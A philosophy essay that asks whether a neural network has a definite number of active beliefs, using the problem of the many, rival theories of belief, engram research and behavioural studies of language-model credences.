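Even if every representation were either fully active or fully inactive, the number of beliefs could be unclear because of what Peter Unger called the problem of the many in 1980. In the version Lewis discusses, a cat called Tibbles is alone on a mat and has 1,000 loose hairs. Tibbles with all these hairs is a good candidate for being the cat, but so is Tibbles minus any single one of them. There are therefore at least 1,001 equally good candidates where there seemed to be one cat.

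A belief in a network can have just as many candidates. Suppose the vehicle of the judgement that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco is a pattern across all 4,096 neurons in a layer, and each neuron contributes equally. Scaled to length 1, the full pattern and a pattern that leaves out one neuron have an inner product of 0.9999, so later layers would respond to them in almost the same way. Any one of the neurons could be left out, which gives 4,097 candidates including the full pattern. If each were a separate judgement, 40 clearly active judgements would become 163,880.

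This problem doesn't depend on activation strength. In *The Mental Problems of the Many*, Unger distinguishes it from the paradox of the heap and from problems of vagueness in general. He considers two collections of droplets in a cloud that are the same except that each includes one droplet at the edge that the other lacks. They can have the same number of droplets and the same mass, so neither is a better candidate for being the cloud.

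Openshaw adds in *Thinking about Many* that the problem would remain even if it were perfectly clear which particles were parts of a cat. The problem needs only the principle that anything that differs very slightly from a typical cat, in the respects that matter for being a cat, is also a cat. This principle does not imply that the second cat is typical, so one cannot apply it repeatedly to produce a paradox of the heap.

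One response is that the belief is distinct from the patterns that constitute it. Lewis rejects this solution for cats. The lumps of matter that would constitute Tibbles the cat have the size and shape of a cat and even purr, so it is hard to deny that they are cats too. Similarly, the patterns in the network would have almost all the effects one expects of the belief, so it would be hard to deny that they are beliefs too.

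Lewis offers two answers of his own, the first of which is supervaluationist. Every acceptable interpretation of "cat" selects exactly one of the candidates, so it is true that there is one cat on the mat, even though it is not true of any particular candidate that it is the cat. By the same reasoning, the layer definitely has one judgement about the bridge's location, even if nothing determines whether a certain neuron is part of that judgement's vehicle.

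In his second answer, he accepts that all the candidates are cats but notes that any two are almost identical because they share nearly all their parts. In everyday contexts, "There is one cat" can mean only that some cat is there and that any others are almost identical to it. Similarly, someone counting the roads a person must cross may count two roads as one where they have merged.

Lewis recommends combining the two answers because almost-identity does not cover every case. If it is unclear whether Fred's house includes the attached garage, the two candidates for his house differ by the garage, so they are not almost identical. But Fred has one house on either interpretation. A judgement about the bridge could also have an optional part, such as a component for California.

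Both answers have critics. *Supervaluations and the problem of the many* (McKinnon 2002) argues that supervaluations do not solve the problem and that similar considerations count against the epistemicist's solution. *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many* (López de Sa 2014) rejects the supervaluationist answer and defends the one based on almost-identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* reports Hud Hudson's objection to the almost-identity answer, which is that even when we count by strict identity, there seems to be only one cloud in the sky, not millions.

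Almost-identity works well for the 4,097 patterns because their directions are much closer to one another than to those of unrelated judgements. It works less well when representations form a continuous series because, as Lewis notes, many steps of almost-identity can lead from one thing to something entirely distinct. For example, two directions with an inner product of 0.99 are about 8 degrees apart, so eleven such steps can lead to an almost perpendicular direction. If a network represents positions along a curve, there may be no natural place where one representation ends and the next begins.

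Another method is to count only things that do not overlap. When a square has both diagonals drawn, Lewis defends the answer that there are four triangles, although each half of the square is a triangle too. On his analysis, "There are four triangles" is true because four of them do not overlap one another and every other triangle overlaps at least one of the four. But the same analysis also makes "There are two triangles" true, because the two halves on either side of a diagonal meet the same conditions.

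For networks in superposition, this method also depends on what counts as overlap. Nearly every neuron in a layer may contribute to each of 40 judgements. If sharing neurons counts as overlap, all 40 overlap and the method gives a count of one. Counting them as 40 requires comparing their directions or effects.

There could also be more contents than vehicles. Openshaw argues that if there are many cats where Tibbles sits, a single thought about "that cat" may have many contents, one about each cat. A bridge has loose flakes of paint just as a cat has loose hairs, so one judgement about the bridge could also have many contents. To count it as one judgement, someone could count vehicles, or treat contents about almost identical objects as the same.

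Unger thinks the problem is more serious for minds than for bodies. He can accept that many overlapping digestive systems all digest the same piece of chocolate, since this seems to be little more than a choice of words. But he finds it incredible that many overlapping brains each produce a separate person who tastes it. If an occurrent belief is a state with a certain role in processing, the many candidates resemble the digestive systems, and treating them as one belief is a reasonable convention. If an occurrent belief has to be a conscious experience, a convention about counting would not settle how many experiences there are.

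## Whether having beliefs requires a definite number of them

Whether a network with no definite number of active beliefs can still have beliefs depends partly on what a belief is. On some theories, each belief is a separate item in the mind, while on others, talk of beliefs describes a single complex state or a pattern of behaviour.

### Beliefs as sentences

Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are separate items. According to Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), Fodor thought beliefs are real only if the pattern people notice when they explain one another's behaviour also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain. These structures would be sentences in an internal code, the language of thought. Lewis explains in *Reduction of Mind* that each belief is then one sentence in a "belief box", the store of sentences the person accepts.

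An indeterminate count would be a bigger problem for the language-of-thought theory than for other theories of belief, because the theory treats beliefs as sentence-like representations, and sentences are normally easy to count. But a page with 40 clearly printed sentences and 12 partly faded ones has legible sentences, even though it has no definite number of them. A language-of-thought theorist can likewise say that a network with some faintly active representations has beliefs but no definite number of them. The theory would face a more serious problem if a network's activity did not divide into sentences at all, even when every representation was strongly active.

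### Beliefs as dispositions

Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to match closely enough the stereotype of a person who believes it. Someone who believes that the ice on a lake is thin would normally say so, avoid walking on it and be surprised to see a lorry drive across. A person who says that the ice is thick but refuses to step on it matches the stereotype only in part, and there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether that person believes the ice is thin.

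Dispositions don't divide neatly into beliefs. The tendency to stay off the ice is equally part of believing that it is thin, that it is dangerous and that it would not hold a lorry. A dispositionalist therefore has no reason to expect a definite number of beliefs. A dispositionalist can also doubt the first premise of the argument from graded activation, that an occurrent belief is a tokening of a representation. Stalnaker points out in *Lewis on Intentionality* that the mechanisms behind a disposition might have scattered components, none of which represents anything by itself.

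### Beliefs as interpretations

Interpretivists start from how people explain and predict behaviour. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that any system is a believer if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. He doubts that anyone could devise an agreed method of counting beliefs, yet he estimates that such a method would show at least 90% of a person's beliefs to be relevant truths that experience had made available.

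Donald Davidson's principle of charity requires us to interpret people so that most of their beliefs are true. But as Treanor (2013) reports in *The Measure of Knowledge*, Davidson conceded that "most" has no clear meaning here because there is "no useful way to count beliefs". He preferred to say that we should presume a belief true if it fits with a large mass of other beliefs.

Dennett also explains why beliefs seem discrete. He compares two ways of making a striped picture. The first starts with sharp black and white bars and adds random specks. The second starts with dots that cluster around five positions and thin out gradually between them. A program then repeatedly picks a few neighbouring pixels and gives them all the majority colour, which creates new edges. Fodor's theory resembles the first method. Dennett thinks belief is more like the second, because people have to express gradual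 and complicated states in separate words. Applying a threshold to graded activations can create sharp boundaries in the same way.

In *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, Brons (2019) develops this analogy into the view that a report of a belief describes what someone believes without specifying the belief's exact content. If so, several reports may describe the same state, and the number of accurate reports is not the number of beliefs.

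### Belief as a map

Lewis considers a piece of paper containing the information that one suburb of Melbourne, Collingwood, is east of another, Fitzroy. If the paper is covered in writing, one might be able to tear off a scrap that contains only this information. If it is a map, any scrap that shows this will also show something else, such as that the two suburbs are adjacent. If belief is like a map, no part of it is exactly one belief, and "beliefs" is a "bogus plural", like "the blues" or "the mumps".

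Lewis thinks ordinary psychology leaves open whether the plural "beliefs" is bogus. He compares this to shivering, which does not seem to consist of a number of shivers. But suppose each pulse from a control neuron causes four seconds of shivering, and the neuron fires every two seconds. The shivering would then consist of overlapping shivers, and the plural "shivers" would be genuine.

He also suggests that a neural network is even less like a page of writing than a map is, and compares it to a hologram, which blurs all over when someone breaks it. But a network in superposition may be closer to the overlapping shivers, because one can subtract a single feature's contribution even though every neuron carries part of it.

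Stalnaker objects to Lewis that "beliefs" refers to the propositions a person believes, not to the vehicles that represent them, so a single map can give someone many beliefs. Swapping Collingwood and Fitzroy on the map would change some of these beliefs and leave most of them the same. Beliefs could therefore change a few at a time even if the map had no separate part for each one.

Treanor replies that propositions are also hard to count. He borrows Gottlob Frege's example, "Because ice is less dense than water, it floats on water." This sentence involves the thoughts that ice is less dense than water, that anything less dense than water floats on it, and that ice floats on water. The third follows from the first two, and the whole sentence expresses a fourth. It is unclear whether someone who believed only these four different thoughts would have exactly four beliefs.

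### Clouds, boiling and seas

A sky can have clouds without having a definite number of them. Two large clouds joined by a thin wisp might count as one or two, and a patch of haze might or might not count as a cloud. This doesn't mean the sky is clear, because a clear sky has a definite number of clouds, namely zero.

For the network with 40 clearly active representations and 12 borderline ones, every acceptable count is at least 40, so the network definitely has some beliefs if those 40 qualify as beliefs in other respects. If it had only the 12 borderline representations, the acceptable counts would run from 0 to 12. It would then be indeterminate whether the network had any active beliefs, which would not imply that it had none.

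Lewis argues similarly that boiling is a physical process even though no exact point separates it from simmering. He adds that when a simple mental classification is vague, some subtler one still applies. For instance, a borderline representation has a definite strength and definite effects on later layers.

Lewis also changed his mind about what happens when two states fill the role of one mental state equally well. He first thought the name of the mental state would then refer to nothing, but later preferred to call the name ambiguous. On his later view, thousands of nearly identical candidates for the judgement about the Golden Gate Bridge would not mean there was no such judgement.

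The comparison with clouds is less convincing if the problem is that nothing determines what one belief is. Treanor borrows a better comparison from Peter Geach. People speak of the seven seas, but no one could start counting the seas, because the word "sea" does not divide the world's water in the way that "letter" divides a line of print. If "belief" is like "sea", then according to Treanor the notion of *a belief* is defective but the notion of believing is not. A network could then believe that the door is locked even if there is no answer to how many beliefs it has, just as a ship can be at sea even if there is no answer to how many seas there are.

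### Beliefs as causes

Someone could reply that beliefs differ from clouds because explanations cite particular beliefs as causes. If an aircraft shakes in a cloud, we can describe the moving air and droplets instead of the cloud without losing anything. But saying that Inspector Clouseau relied on his belief about the train implies that his belief about the hotel played no part. A description of his whole state of mind could replace this explanation only if it preserved that distinction. On this view, beliefs must be separate items to be causes, and separate items can be counted.

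Lewis accepts that one could define the belief that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy as the state of having some mental map or other that shows this, but he denies that such a state could be a cause. He compares it to saying that some meat cooked because it was "either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora", when the frying cooked it. If belief is map-like, he thinks, we can still explain an action by saying that someone has beliefs according to which, among other things, Collingwood is east of Fitzroy. But the cause is then the whole system of beliefs, which makes it hard to say that Clouseau used one belief and not the other.

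Dennett has a less demanding idea of a cause. He argues that something has causal power if changing it makes a predictable difference, whether or not there is a separate structure for it. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign will attract more people to a restaurant in New York than to one in Tokyo, and its meaning to the people who see it predicts its effect better than its colour or lettering does. Egan's reply to Ramsey, Stich and Garon, that beliefs can be discrete causes without having separate parts, also supports Dennett's view.

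The appeal to causes does show that some beliefs must be distinct. If the train belief caused Clouseau's conclusion and the hotel belief did not, they must be two beliefs. But this does not require him to have a definite number of beliefs, just as one can find out which of two clouds produced a hailstorm without counting every cloud.

The main threat to such explanations is leakage between beliefs. Leakage can blur the difference between the train and hotel judgements even if a sharp cut-off makes the number of active judgements definite. Conversely, two judgements could be easy to separate in a network with a dozen borderline judgements elsewhere. Vagueness in the count makes an explanation vague only if the explanation cites a borderline judgement.

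### Counting human knowledge

People's beliefs may be no easier to count than a network's. Treanor quotes the philosopher Michael Williams, who compares counting his beliefs to counting the drops of water in a bucket. Williams believes his dog is in the garden, and asks whether he also believes that it is not in the house, not in the basement and not in Siberia. Treanor observes that philosophers often say in passing that beliefs cannot be counted, but less often explain why.

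Treanor's main question is what it means to know more than one did at the age of ten. The natural answer, that one knows a larger number of truths, runs into a problem if there are infinitely many truths. After a person learns a million of them, the set of truths they don't know is exactly as large as before, so if ignorance were a matter of number, no one could become less ignorant by learning. One could say instead that a person is less ignorant because the new set of unknown truths is only a part of the old one, but this works only for people who have forgotten nothing.

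Even when the number of truths someone knows is finite, it can be a poor measure of how much they know. Treanor imagines that Smith has learned everything in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, while Jones has spent his life in a windowless room, pulling out a tape measure and memorising each reading. For every truth that Smith learns, Jones learns one like "on the 18,756,391st pull, it read between 55 and 56 inches". Jones knows at least as many truths as Smith, but Smith obviously knows more. Treanor concludes that how much someone knows depends on how similar the real world is to the world as they believe it to be.

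These examples show that people can have knowledge, and more of it than they used to, without the number of truths they know being what matters. They do not prove that beliefs have no definite number. Jones's readings could be countable and their number would still be a bad measure of his knowledge.

### Unsettled vehicles in the brain

Neuroscientists who study memory have a similar problem with vehicles. An "engram" is whatever in the brain retains a memory and allows a person or animal to recall it. In *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace describes competing theories on which engrams are molecules, connections between neurons, or groups of neurons. She distinguishes choosing between these candidates from drawing boundaries around any one of them. For example, if researchers count a few more neurons as part of a group, they may have described the same vehicle more accurately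 or picked out a new one.

In a preprint, *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace explains how researchers identify vehicles in practice. They can modify an animal's genes so that active neurons glow green, and treat the glowing neurons as a unit. But connections between neurons differ from brain to brain and change from moment to moment, so researchers cannot expect to find exactly the same pattern twice. They average over some details and ignore others until the patterns match, and they often set boundaries by convention, for instance with a threshold for statistical significance. Mace thinks that this is a reasonable way to do neuroscience, but that it does not show that the vehicles are real.

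She regards both problems as gaps in our knowledge. In this respect, artificial networks are easier to study than brains. Mace notes that experimenters can't keep the rest of a brain unchanged while they change one part of it. In an artificial network, they can record every activation exactly, change one component at a chosen layer, and run the same input again.

Better instruments will not make "active enough" precise, and this problem is much the same for brains and networks. Neurons can fire at many rates, and Mace asks how far above baseline a neuron's firing rate must be to count as significant. If the lack of a natural cut-off showed that networks have no beliefs, a similar argument would probably show that people have none. There are better reasons to doubt that networks have beliefs, such as uncertainty about whether they accept the propositions they represent.

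### Measuring beliefs through behaviour

Some researchers attribute beliefs to language models without looking for internal states that carry them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's responses to many different prompts about the same case. Models decided whether to test patients for chronic kidney disease, read transcripts of Werewolf (a game in which players try to identify a secret werewolf among them), and forecast the results of social science experiments, with 500 cases in each setting.

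Nine models each received 16 prompts for every case. Three prompts asked how likely a claim was, such as that a certain player was the werewolf, and the other 13 asked for a decision. One prompt might offer a bet that gained two points if the player was the werewolf and lost one point otherwise. To maximise its expected score, a model should accept the bet if its credence that the player is the werewolf is above 1/3. Other prompts stated the same threshold directly or implied it through the penalties for different mistakes.

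Smolin and Wilder assumed that the probability of a positive decision depends on the model's credence z according to the formula

logit(probability of a positive decision) = α + β logit(z)

where logit(z) is ln(z/(1 − z)) and β is positive, so a higher credence always makes the decision more likely. Each decision prompt has its own α and β, but all the responses to a case share the same z. After estimating these constants from one set of cases, they turned to new cases, inferred z from some of a model's responses and predicted the others.

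For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60–90% of the variance in the responses. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Replacing z with two numbers did not detectably improve them. For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Weaker models often acted only at a higher credence when the prompt described the decision as a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

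These results support the claim that capable models behave as if they have beliefs about such questions. They do not show how many beliefs a model has, because Smolin and Wilder chose the proposition for each case and assigned it a single number. Also, z summarises responses to separate prompts, so it describes a stable tendency more than an occurrent belief. The evidence covers only yes-or-no questions in three settings.

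Dennett would accept predictive success as evidence of belief, but others want to know what produces the behaviour. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) discusses Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Real language models work differently, since they can produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But the machine could pass the same behavioural test. Someone who denies that the machine has beliefs is relying on facts about its internal workings, and these need not include a definite number of active states.

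Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about a case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. On average, about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. Copies of one model can therefore reach different beliefs in different conversations. Anyone counting a network's beliefs has to decide whether they belong to the model as a whole or to each conversation. This problem rarely arises for people, so in this respect a network's beliefs are harder to count.

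### Rival interpretations

Marcus Ashby's *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises a different problem for Chalmers's proposal of thought logging. Interpretivism holds that a system's beliefs and desires are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. But by an old argument of Quine's and Davidson's, several incompatible sets of attitudes might do this equally well. There would then be no unique sequence of attitudes to log, and the log would depend partly on the interpreter's choices. Ashby concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or justify constraints strict enough to select one set.

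Part of the difficulty is that an interpreter can adjust beliefs and desires together. Suppose a model advises someone not to open a door. It might believe the room is on fire and want the person to be safe, or believe the room contains a present and want to keep it a surprise. Further questions could distinguish between these interpretations, but, as Stalnaker notes, almost any beliefs can make behaviour rational if the interpreter is free to change the desires.

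The formula that Smolin and Wilder used has a small version of this problem. A model with a credence of 0.2 and a threshold of 1/3 for accepting a bet makes the same choices as a model with a credence of 1/3 and a threshold of 1/2. In both cases, the threshold is twice the credence when both are expressed as odds. Smolin and Wilder remove the ambiguity by assuming that a model's stated probabilities equal its credences on average. The assumption is reasonable, but the choices alone do not justify it.

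Rival interpretations could be a more serious problem than a vague cut-off. A vague cut-off leaves the clearly active beliefs on every list, whereas two rival logs could differ even on whether the network believes the door is locked. However, the same argument applies to people, and experiments on activations can rule out some interpretations that fit the network's behaviour.

### Claims that need a count

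Many useful claims about a network's beliefs do not depend on how many it has:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| It now takes the door to be locked | One particular state |
| It is more confident that the door is locked than that the window is | Two credences |
| It has at least one active belief about the door | One clear case |
| Most of its active beliefs are true | A proportion, so a way of counting |
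| It has exactly 45 active beliefs | A definite number |

A claim about a proportion can be definitely true even if there is no definite total. Suppose that 30 of the network's 40 clearly active beliefs are true and all 12 borderline ones are false. Lowering the cut-off to include the borderline beliefs reduces the share of true ones from 75% to 58%, so most are true wherever the cut-off is. If only 24 of the 40 are true, the share drops from 60% to 46%, and "most of its active beliefs are true" is correct only if the total is 47 or less.

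The share of beliefs that are true can depend on how one divides them up, even if the cut-off is sharp. In the first case, ten of the 40 clearly active beliefs are false. If each of those ten joins two false claims with "and", and each claim also counts as a belief, there are 30 false beliefs instead of ten, and the share of true beliefs falls from 75% to 50%. A better way to measure a network's accuracy is to report how many of a fixed set of questions it answers correctly, because one can count the questions without having to count beliefs.
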